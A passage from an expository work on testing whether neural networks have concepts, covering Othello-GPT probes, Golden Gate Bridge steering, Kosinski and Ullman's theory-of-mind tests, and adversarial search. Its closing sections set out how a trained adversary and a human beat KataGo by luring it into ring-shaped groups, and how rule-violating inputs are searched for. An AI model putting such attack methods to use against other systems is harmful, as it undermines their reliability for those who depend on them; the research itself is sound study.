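| Disc changes owner | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

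They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting this direction for one such disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a much less complete effect.

From about halfway through a game, the right moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the right board, and this became more common towards the end. This fits the earlier suggestion that the model falls back on rules of thumb near the end of a game. Yet interventions after move 30 still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The simplest explanation is that the model uses the encoded board even when it also has another method. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the interventions to show that the encoded board "causally determines" the model's outputs, though "influences" would be safer.

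### One board or many rules

The interventions show that the encoded board affects the moves, but not how the model computes the board or uses it to choose moves. The model might apply one general procedure or a large collection of rules for particular squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that other researchers had found to follow such a rule. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is wrong as a rule of Othello because it doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4. The rule also covers only particular squares, so the model needs other rules for the same pattern elsewhere.

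Singh and colleagues looked for more of these rules by fitting a decision tree to each unit. Each tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active the unit will be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units.

Singh and colleagues tested the rules by ablation. For each square, they chose a pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and set the units for that pattern to zero. They then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with control positions where a different pattern did. Outside the middle sixteen squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value 34% of the time, compared with 8% for the controls. The average fall was 6.2 percentage points, compared with 3.1. So the units matter for the patterns the trees describe, but the model must have other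 ways of finding the same moves. Singh and colleagues cite circuits for flipping discs that do not work by such rules.

These findings fit with a board record, since the trees worked about as well on the board that probes read from the activations as on the real one. The record also has some general structure. The linear probes use 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares, with one per state. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these directions with a code for each square, a code for each state and a rule for combining the two. Their probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 57.5% as many parameters. This suggests that "C4 is mine" and "C4 is yours" share a component, much as Evans's generality constraint would require.

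Interventions based on this code produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. However, Lee and colleagues searched for the right intervention strength separately for each test position, which makes success easier than with one fixed strength.

A model can also get the moves right without a complete representation of the board, because two different boards can allow exactly the same moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found that models had often recovered just enough of the board to work out the next move. When they got the board wrong, the legal moves on their board often matched those on the real one.

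Training data also matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether a model has one consistent representation of the game or only local fragments. A model trained on random Othello games passed these tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Similarly, in the original experiment, the copy trained on expert games ranked an illegal move first 5.17% of the time, and the best probes misclassified 9.4% of its board squares. Experts avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so predicting their games requires less complete knowledge of the rules.

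Other follow-ups show how common the board record is, rather than whether models use it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that a linear map could closely align their internal representations. They consider this stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier studies offered. It is good evidence that the models encode similar things, but Yuan and Søgaard's case rests on comparing representations rather than changing them.

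*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from the Othello experiments that Othello-GPT has a "systematic understanding" of the game and the board. The experiments are strong evidence that the model has a record of the board and uses it to predict moves, but weaker evidence that its understanding is systematic. Someone who understands enclosing a disc can apply the idea anywhere on the board, whereas at least part of Othello-GPT seems to handle each location separately.

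### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In Othello, a researcher can calculate exactly which moves should follow from a change to the board, but there is no such list of right answers for a large language model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and for pictures of it. Its strongest activations occurred only when the input involved the bridge. The researchers then steered the model by holding the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz report that when someone asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge, where it would usually have replied that it had no physical form. It also brought conversations on other topics back to the bridge.

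The experiment shows that the feature can change what the model writes, and that the change concerns the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also call the feature a lever that the system "actively exploits", which steering alone does not show. No ordinary input drives the feature to ten times its maximum, so the result does not establish how much the model relies on it when asked for the name of the orange bridge in San Francisco. A more direct test would be to switch the feature off and ask that question. If the model still answered correctly, it must have another way of finding the name.

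Steering also doesn't establish what the feature means. If it makes the model keep mentioning the bridge, the feature could represent the bridge itself or merely make words about it more likely. *Xeno-Interpretability* points out that researchers can establish a causal effect without knowing what the representation means. It recommends looking for candidate features on one set of data and testing their effects on another, with a procedure fixed beforehand.

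An interchange intervention could narrow down what the feature represents. A researcher might copy the feature's activation from a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge into one about the Brooklyn Bridge, suppress any Brooklyn Bridge feature, and ask which city the bridge is in. A feature that only makes certain words more likely might lead the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge without changing the city it names. If the feature is connected to the model's other information about the bridge, the answer should change from New York to San Francisco.

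The steered model's statement that it is a bridge is false, but it is a poor counterexample to the claim that the model has the concept, because the researchers produced the error by forcing the feature to an extreme value.

### When a successful intervention misleads

An intervention can work through a part of the network that is normally idle. Suppose that a layer has three units and that the model writes "are" when unit 3 plus twice unit 2 is positive, and "is" otherwise. Unit 1 encodes the subject's number but has no effect, and unit 2 is zero for every ordinary sentence. A researcher patches the average of units 1 and 2, which is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones.

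| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Average of units 1 and 2 | Next word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular subject | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Plural subject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | are |
| Singular subject, after the patch | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | are |

The patch adds 1 to each of the two units to raise the average along this direction from −0.5 to 0.5. The verb changes as predicted, but only because unit 2 now has a value it never has without the patch. In ordinary sentences, unit 3 alone determines the verb.

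Researchers can guard against this by checking whether each part they alter varies in normal use, and by also trying ablation. Setting units 1 and 2 to zero would not change any verbs in ordinary sentences. That result would not be conclusive in a real network, because another part might take over the function of the part removed. Nanda and colleagues mention such self-repair as a possible reason they had to intervene on many layers of Othello-GPT.

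Another problem with causal abstraction is that its results depend on how researchers match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. Suppose that a layer keeps a, b and c in three separate units and the next layer adds all three in one step. Copying the first two units from B into A gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm "add a and b first" predicts. Copying the last two gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as the algorithm "add b and c first" predicts. The network matches both algorithms, although it never computes a + b or b + c.

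Complicated maps make this problem much worse. An unrestricted map could recover the input from the activations, compute whatever the algorithm needs, and output new activations that lead to the predicted answer. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues argued that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. If so, a perfect match would be evidence about the map rather than the network.

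The usual reply is to restrict the maps before the experiment, for example to linear ones, much as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg restrict the functions in their definition of a world model. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a concept that a network encodes in another way, but the restriction lets them make the definite claim that the network implements a particular algorithm under maps of a specified kind. The Othello result became more convincing when Nanda and colleagues replaced a nonlinear procedure with adding one vector per layer. An untrained network is a useful baseline here too, and *Markovian Circuit Tracing* includes one.

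A good average can hide failures even when the method is sound. In the first Othello experiment, the model's chosen moves and the legal moves were equal in number, so each illegal move it chose counted as two errors, because it also left out a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors per board over 1,000 reachable boards is about 120 errors, or 60 wrong moves, so at most about 60 boards (6%) had a wrong prediction. That is a good result, but the average does not show whether those boards have something in common.

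In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on both ordinary Othello and variants with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost enclosed discs in a line change colour, so the same list of moves can lead to a different board than in ordinary Othello. Directions that probes had learned from one game could change the model's internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions, which suggests that the model used a common code for both. A separate set of components helped determine which game's rules it applied.

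When Chawla and colleagues ablated those components, the total probability that the model gave to valid moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability it gave to moves valid only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. The components mattered most for the few inputs where the two sets of rules disagree, so a researcher who looked only at the total for valid moves might have missed their importance.

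### What a failed intervention refutes

Network S, another invented adding network, shows why a failed intervention often says little about whether a concept is present. Its activations are

unit 1 = a + b + 3c

unit 2 = a + b − c

and its answer is the average of the two units, which is always a + b + c. For input A the units are 12 and 0, and for input B they are 27 and 3.

Copying unit 1 from B into A gives (27 + 0)/2 = 13.5, and copying unit 2 gives (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5. Neither result is the predicted 12, so neither unit holds the subtotal by itself. But the weighted combination (unit 1 + 3 × unit 2)/4 always equals a + b. Adding 6 to both units in A raises this combination from 3 to 9 and leaves the network's information about c unchanged. The units are then 18 and 6, and the answer is (18 + 6)/2 = 12. The failed copies therefore refuted the claims that a single unit held the subtotal,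 which was in a direction across both units.

An intervention can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. One of Chawla and colleagues' models learned ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost discs change colour. Steering at layer 5 could switch this model between the games, but steering at earlier or later layers could not. Another model learned ordinary Othello and a variant in which enclosed discs disappear. Steering that model at layer 5 had essentially no effect, while steering at layers 2 and 3 made it strongly favour moves from the variant. Someone who had tried only layer 5 on the second model might have concluded that it did not use any representation of which game it was playing.

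Enlarging the patch until it works does not solve the problem. If a researcher copies both units of network S from B into A, the network outputs 15, the answer to B. The same would happen in P, Q or R, because the rest of each network depends only on those two units. A patch that covers everything must succeed, so its success provides no evidence about the subtotal.

As with failed probes, two inputs with different subtotals but identical activations would be stronger evidence. In network Q, for example, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) have subtotals of 3 and 4, but both give activations of 1 and 5, so nothing later in Q could use the difference in subtotals.

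## What one wrong answer refutes

People often take one striking mistake as proof that a network lacks a concept. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever or whatever has concept C answers case x correctly.
2. The network answered x wrongly.
3. So the network does not have C.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Anyone can check what the network answered, so the argument depends on the claim that having C guarantees the right answer to x. For most concepts it doesn't, since someone who has the concept of a cat can mistake a skunk for one at dusk. The claim becomes plausible only with further assumptions:

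- A₁: the network took the question as the tester meant it;
- A₂: x is a clear case, with a right answer that the tester knows;
- A₃: nothing else interfered, such as poor light, a distraction or a lack of time.

The repaired premise is that C, A₁, A₂ and A₃ together guarantee a correct answer. A wrong answer then implies only that at least one of the four is false.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone, because physicists need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. One of his examples was the discovery that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Physicists who held that light consists of particles had predicted the opposite. Duhem thought the result refuted their system of assumptions as a whole, and that someone could have kept the particle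 hypothesis and changed other parts of the system.

Testers can check the assumptions about a network separately. Rudman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which had miscounted the sides of irregular polygons, did far better when the prompt directed it to labels on the figure. This casts doubt on A₃. The ungrammatical sentences labeled "grammatical" in a standard collection violated A₂.

Nearly everyone misidentifies a cat at some point. Counting any error as proof that C is missing would therefore imply that hardly anyone has the concept of a cat, even though it would avoid the extra assumptions.

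### Competence and performance

The assumption that nothing interfered relies on the distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965 between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". A listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses may know the grammar but run short of memory.

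Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish between performance and competence in machines, as psychologists do in infants and animals. Babies seem to know that unsupported objects fall, even though they drop their toys. When they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one that is supported. They apparently drop their toys because they cannot yet control their hands well.

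Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons with machines fair, each with a case in which an apparent difference shrank.

Researchers can test networks under human visual limits. Changes too faint for people to see can make an image classifier mislabel a picture, for example by calling a panda a gibbon. But networks receive the exact value of every pixel, while human eyes blur fine detail. Researchers therefore looked for changes that still fooled networks when the images first passed through a model of the retina. The changes that made the networks label a cat as a dog gave the cat dog-like features, and people who saw the picture briefly also tended to call it a dog.

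Researchers can also test people under a network's constraints. Some classifiers label patterns that look meaningless to people "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list with no "none of these" option. When people had to choose from labels on that list, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance. This makes the classifiers' answers less bizarre, although agreement above chance is weak evidence that people and networks see the patterns alike.

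Sometimes a fair test has to use different materials for people and networks. People can recognise an airplane from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops abruptly. Networks' accuracy fell gradually on the same pieces, which researchers had selected by testing people. When other researchers selected pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped abruptly too.

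A difference between people and networks that remains under fair testing is better evidence that the networks lack competence. In a 2018 study that Firestone describes, nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem of this kind, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and blurred vision could not explain why people did better. The result is strong evidence about those networks, but not about later designs.

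A defender can also use the distinction as an excuse, blaming any failure on some unnamed limit. Firestone's examples avoid this problem because in each one researchers named a limit, changed it and measured whether the failure went away.

### Faults, wrong conclusions and slips

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing distinguished two kinds of error in response to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. "Errors of functioning" come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. "Errors of conclusion" can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that works perfectly can still make one, for example by typing "0 = 1". A machine that generalises from past observations will also reach some false conclusions, even if its method is sensible.

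Nearly all wrong answers from networks are errors of conclusion, in which the computer does the arithmetic correctly but the answer is false. A fault in the computer's memory could cause an error of functioning, which would not be evidence about whether the network has concept C. Turing's distinction fits networks imperfectly, though, because engineers design the training and not the weights. If they train a network to recognise squares and it learns to measure area instead, it doesn't do what they wanted, but no part of the machine is faulty.

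A network can give a wrong answer because of a performance limit even when the computer running it has no fault. For example, a network may miscount triangles because it fails to keep track of which ones it has already counted, but it may still be able to recognise a triangle. Someone defending the network can therefore call the wrong answer a slip.

One reply to this defence is that slips are irregular, and a retry or more time usually removes them. A person who forgets to carry may answer "115" to 68 + 57 once, but will usually get 125 on another try. If someone answers "5" every time and stands by it after checking, forgetting to carry is no longer a good explanation.

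Retrying is less simple with a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a word other than the most probable one. At a temperature of 0, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so repeating the question doesn't show whether a wrong answer was a slip or a settled mistake. A tester can raise the temperature and collect many answers, or change details that should not matter, such as names and the order of the options. The tester can also give the model more time by letting it write out its reasoning before it answers.

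### How far one failure should lower confidence

A tester who cannot be certain of A₁, A₂ and A₃ can still estimate how much a failure should lower confidence that a network has C. The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. Suppose that the tester is 90% confident at first. A network with C fails a clear case 2% of the time, and a network without it fails 50% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the network has C after it fails one such case is

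(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.018 / 0.068 ≈ 26%

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary networks, of which 900 have C:

| | Networks with C | Networks without C | Share with C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All networks | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Fail one clear case chosen in advance | 18 | 50 | 26% |
| Fail at least once in a long search | 540 | 95 | 85% |

One failure makes a confident tester doubt that the network has C, because networks without C are 25 times as likely to fail. How far confidence falls depends heavily on how clear the case is. If networks with C failed it 20% of the time, the tester's confidence would fall only to 78%.

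The last row of the table covers a tester who keeps trying inputs until the network fails. Such a search can succeed even if the network has C, because a network that gets 2% of clear cases wrong has about a 60% chance of getting at least one wrong in 45. Suppose that a search finds a failure in 60% of networks with C and 95% of those without it. The second figure is below 100% because some wrong rules fail only on cases that the search misses. Finding a failure should then lower the tester's confidence that the network has C only from 90% to about 85%.

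A search that finds nothing would be more informative. It would leave 360 networks with C and 5 without, raising the tester's confidence to almost 99%.

The 85% reflects only that the search found some failure. The tester can draw a stronger conclusion if the search finds a class of clear cases that the network consistently gets wrong, such as the ring-shaped groups that Go programs misjudge, because scattered mistakes would not produce that pattern.

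### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Researchers disagreed about how much a few failures should count when they tested language models for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes back, he should look for the cat in the basket.

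In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 tests of this kind. In that first version of the study, a model from the GPT-3.5 family solved 90% of them. When completing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. It also correctly identified what was really in the bag, giving "popcorn" a probability of 100% when Sam looked inside.

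Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details in these two stories so that the original answer was no longer right. The table gives the probability of that original answer for two questions about each story. The first question is what the character believes. The second is what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted with the bag, in one story, and where the person will look for the cat in the other.

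| Change to the story | Belief | Food or search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to tell him that he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
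| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

Some of these cases are clearer than others. If Sam can neither read the label nor see inside the bag, she has no reason to believe it contains popcorn either, although the model still had no good reason to choose "chocolate". In the story with the phone call, the text later states that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could confuse a careful reader. The model's error is much harder to excuse in the story where Sam fills the bag herself.

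Ullman first reported that the model also got the food question wrong for the transparent bag, then found a double space in the prompt. With a single space, the model correctly favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. The correction removed one failure from the list, but it also showed that a detail as irrelevant as an extra space might change some of the model's right answers.

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. A machine that correctly answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261 has an average above 99%, yet it seems not to have learned a general way to multiply.

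The argument is sound when the successes would be expected whether or not the machine has learned the concept. A machine that has memorised small products gets all 100 right, and so does one that can multiply, so a tester who was 90% confident that the machine can multiply should still be 90% confident after seeing those answers. Suppose that 2% of machines that can multiply get 213 × 261 wrong, as do all machines that have only memorised. One failure then lowers the tester's confidence to about 15%. But the 2% has to be realistic. Many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, so a fair test would allow the machine the equivalent of pencil and paper.

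Kosinski revised the tests after criticism from reviewers and other researchers, and published the results as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of the 40 tests now included a false-belief story, three versions in which the character's belief is true, and a copy of all four with the objects or places swapped. A model had to answer two questions about each of the eight stories, and it failed the test if any of the 16 answers was wrong. The GPT-3.5 model that had solved 90% of the original tests solved only 20% of the new ones, so Ullman's doubts about that model were largely justified. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children solve in ordinary false-belief tests. It also correctly answered a story in which a cousin tells Sam what is in the bag, which is similar to the story about the friend that the older model had got wrong.

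Because the scoring is so strict, these percentages understate how often the models answered single questions correctly. If errors were independent, a model that passed 20% of tests would have answered about 90% of questions correctly, and one that passed 75% would have answered about 98% correctly. These conversions are rough because errors probably cluster in particular stories.

Kosinski also replied directly to Ullman that he had altered only two of the 40 tests. Kosinski argued that failing a few tests does not prove that a model can solve none, just as a few white swans do not prove that there are no black ones. This is correct if the claim is only that the model can solve some tests. But Ullman had disputed a general ability, which should extend to every clear case, and failures are evidence against that.

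Kosinski also replied that failures can have causes unrelated to theory of mind. Underprivileged children once failed a question on an intelligence test because they did not know the word "regatta". A model might likewise fail the story about the transparent bag because it does not understand transparency. This is Duhem's point again, since Kosinski kept the claim about theory of mind and questioned another assumption.

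Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They used 14 stories about mislabelled transparent containers, changed a few words at a time, and collected 20 answers to each version. Each model chose between two items, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
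| --- | --- | --- |
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She recognises what the label says instead | Not tested | 27% |
| She visualises what is inside instead | Not tested | 56% |

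Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so the errors probably didn't come from misunderstanding the word. GPT-4 improved most when the story stated that the character recognised the contents. The two control versions in the last rows helped much less, so neither the extra sentence nor the mention of a mental state can account for the whole improvement. Pi and colleagues concluded that the models often failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. They took this as evidence that the models did more than match patterns but lacked a robust, human-like theory of mind.

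Their explanation only partly excuses GPT-4's error, because working out what someone knows from what they can see is a basic part of theory of mind. The result fits a model that can often work out what follows from a character's knowledge but sometimes fails to work out what the character knows.

Kosinski had also argued that anyone who accepts these tests for children must either accept that a model that passes them has theory of mind or give up the tests. Ullman rejected this choice because people judge minds partly by what they know of the processes behind the behaviour. A test can therefore be valid for children but not for a model that may have reached its answers in another way. Keystone sets support the same conclusion, since they work for people only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways.

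The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't show how models from 2025 and 2026 would do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still contrasts GPT-4's success on standard tests with its failures on altered ones, and notes that the standard tests were probably in its training data. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them too, and success on them would now be weak evidence. Ullman expected this and apologised for it in a footnote. Researchers have moved on to other tests, such as the multi-step persuasion task in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compares models with people.

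### What gives a failure weight

A failure is strong evidence that a network lacks the concept C if networks without C would fail in that way much more often than networks with it.

If a network fails because it lacks the concept C, the failure should repeat when the tester asks again, rewords the question or changes the names. A network that has learned C may get a clear case wrong once, but it should rarely make the same mistake in twenty versions of that case.

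A failure is also more informative if a small, relevant edit removes or produces it, because the edit can identify the rule that the network follows. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, imagine a person learning the word for "fire truck" in an unknown language from pictures. Every picture of a fire truck has a small horizontal blue line in it, and no other picture does. Three wrong rules fit these pictures as well as the right one, but altering the line tells them apart:

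| Rule learned | Fire truck, line removed | Fire truck, line tilted | Fire truck, line green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal blue line | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Blue line at any angle | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Any line | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Fire truck | Right | Right | Right |

Thesing and colleagues also conjecture that current training methods force image classifiers in general to learn such false rules. Errors by particular networks can illustrate that conjecture but cannot establish it. To show which rule a model follows, the edit must also change something that a specific rival rule depends on. No plausible rule about popcorn depends on double spaces, so Ullman's double space showed only that the model's answer was unstable.

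If researchers can trace the error to a mechanism inside the network, they no longer have to guess whether it was a slip. For example, an interchange intervention might show that the activations for the words on a label determine the answer whether or not the character can read. Researchers could then use the mechanism to predict errors in new stories and test those predictions.

For a wrong answer to show that a model hasn't learned a concept, the error should persist when the model has more time to think. If the model gives the right answer once it can write out its reasoning, the error was probably due to a limit on performance, at least if the prompt did not supply the missing step.

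Finally, a failure counts for more if people who have the concept don't share it. Two lines of equal length can look unequal when arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, but nobody concludes that the people who misjudge them lack the concept of length. The comparison has to be with how people actually perform. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's name for the bias of scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Firestone adds that critics often compare people at their best with machines in unfavourable conditions.

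GPT-4's failure with transparent containers has several of these features. It recurred in most of the 14 stories, and GPT-4 did much worse than guessing, so random slips cannot explain it. A small relevant edit mostly removed it. According to work that Ullman cites, young children understand that people can see into open containers but not closed ones. But Pi and colleagues limited answers to 30 tokens, which left GPT-4 little room to reason, and their changes to the wording did not reveal what happened inside the model. The failure is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 did not reliably make one inference when it answered quickly, but weaker evidence that it lacked the competence to do so.

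### Searching for broken rules

Researchers can also automate the search for failures. In an ordinary adversarial attack, a program looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes a classifier give a different label. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching instead for pictures on which a network breaks a rule that connects several concepts, such as

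red and octagonal → stop sign

A classifier for traffic signs may have no output for "red" or "octagonal", so they propose training a linear probe for each concept on the network's activations. The search then needs a measure of how badly a picture breaks the rule. They use fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. One of the versions they list uses multiplication for "and" and 1 − p for "not", which gives

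violation = p(red) × p(octagonal) × (1 − p(stop sign))

Suppose the probes give both "red" and "octagonal" 0.9 and the network gives "stop sign" 0.95. The violation is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If a small change to the picture lowers "stop sign" to 0.2 but doesn't affect the other two, the violation rises to about 0.65. Because the measure changes smoothly with the pixels, standard attack methods can find changes that increase it.

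An ordinary attack might succeed by making the network's activations represent the sign as grey. The rule would still hold, because it applies only when the activations represent the sign as red and octagonal. A search for violations rejects that result, because it requires "red" and "octagonal" to remain true while "stop sign" becomes false. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that this extra requirement can only shrink the set of outputs that count as a successful attack.

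The method can also find problems when the network's answer is correct. If the rule is that every stop sign is octagonal, a search could find a picture that the network still labels "stop sign" although the probe no longer detects an octagon. An ordinary attack would not count this picture as a success because the label has not changed.

Dankworth and Schwalbe describe the method as work in progress, and only hypothesise that the examples it finds will be especially useful for retraining networks. A violation may also come from the probe rather than the network, and they expect that fooling the probes will generally be easier than breaking the connection between concepts and label. A tester would therefore have to check each violation for the features that make a failure significant, particularly since searching hard enough will probably turn up a violation in most networks.

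The rule can also be wrong. If the rule is that every red octagonal object is a stop sign, a network breaks it by correctly classifying a red octagonal wall clock as not a stop sign.

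## Go programs that misjudge ring-shaped groups

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one, and later programs became even stronger. In 2022, researchers found that they could reliably beat some of these programs by getting them to build a large ring-shaped group of stones. Human players have no special difficulty with rings, so the discovery raised the question of whether the programs had ever learned what a liberty is.

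### Stones, groups and liberties

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a board cross. A full-sized board has 19 lines in each direction. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along a line are connected, and connected stones form a group. The empty points next to a group along the lines are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

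A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties. Three stones in a row have eight: three above, three below and one at each end. An empty point counts once, even if it touches two stones of the group.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, but the rules forbid placing a stone that would have no liberties unless it captures something. A group is dead if its owner can't save it, even while its stones are still on the board. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the one with more liberties usually captures the other, so players have to count liberties. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

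A ring is a group that surrounds some of the opponent's stones and connects back to itself. As with any group, its liberties are the empty points next to it, both inside and outside the ring.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates how good each move in a position is and how likely the player is to win. A search then looks ahead, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

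Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first played early versions of KataGo without search, then stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary won because KataGo, playing without search, sometimes passed when it was behind under the scoring rules in use, and two passes in a row end a game of Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It won by capturing ring-shaped groups, with or without the rule. The table gives the second adversary's results against the ordinary KataGo.

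| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 128 visits per move plays better than any human, and that 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

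The adversary is a weak player. A Go novice among the researchers beat it, and it had a novice's ranking after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

### How a game unfolds

In one typical game, the adversary played White against KataGo with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small square group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. From move 74, it gradually surrounded the black stones around that group, and KataGo connected those stones into a ring.

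KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before White's move 189. Wang and colleagues think that even someone with only a few months' experience might have found a way. But KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring, and with it the game. In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

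People can carry out the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned it from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. The attack therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, or on a pattern too subtle for people to notice, like the noise that made a network label a panda a "gibbon".

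The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, though far less often, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). It had not trained against either, and its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. A novice should almost never beat such programs. One of the researchers calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-rated human would rank among the world's best 250, in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. The adversary won these games by capturing rings too, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand in the same way. The low percentages are therefore good evidence of a shared weakness, although they don't show how often an adversary trained against Leela Zero would win.

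### Counting around a ring

David Wu, KataGo's author, proposed an explanation in the same discussion. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Information about a distant part of a group has to travel from stone to stone over many layers. Wu suggests that the network learned to pass liberty counts along this way. For example, a stone that receives a count of 3 from the east and has one liberty of its own would pass a count of 4 to the west.

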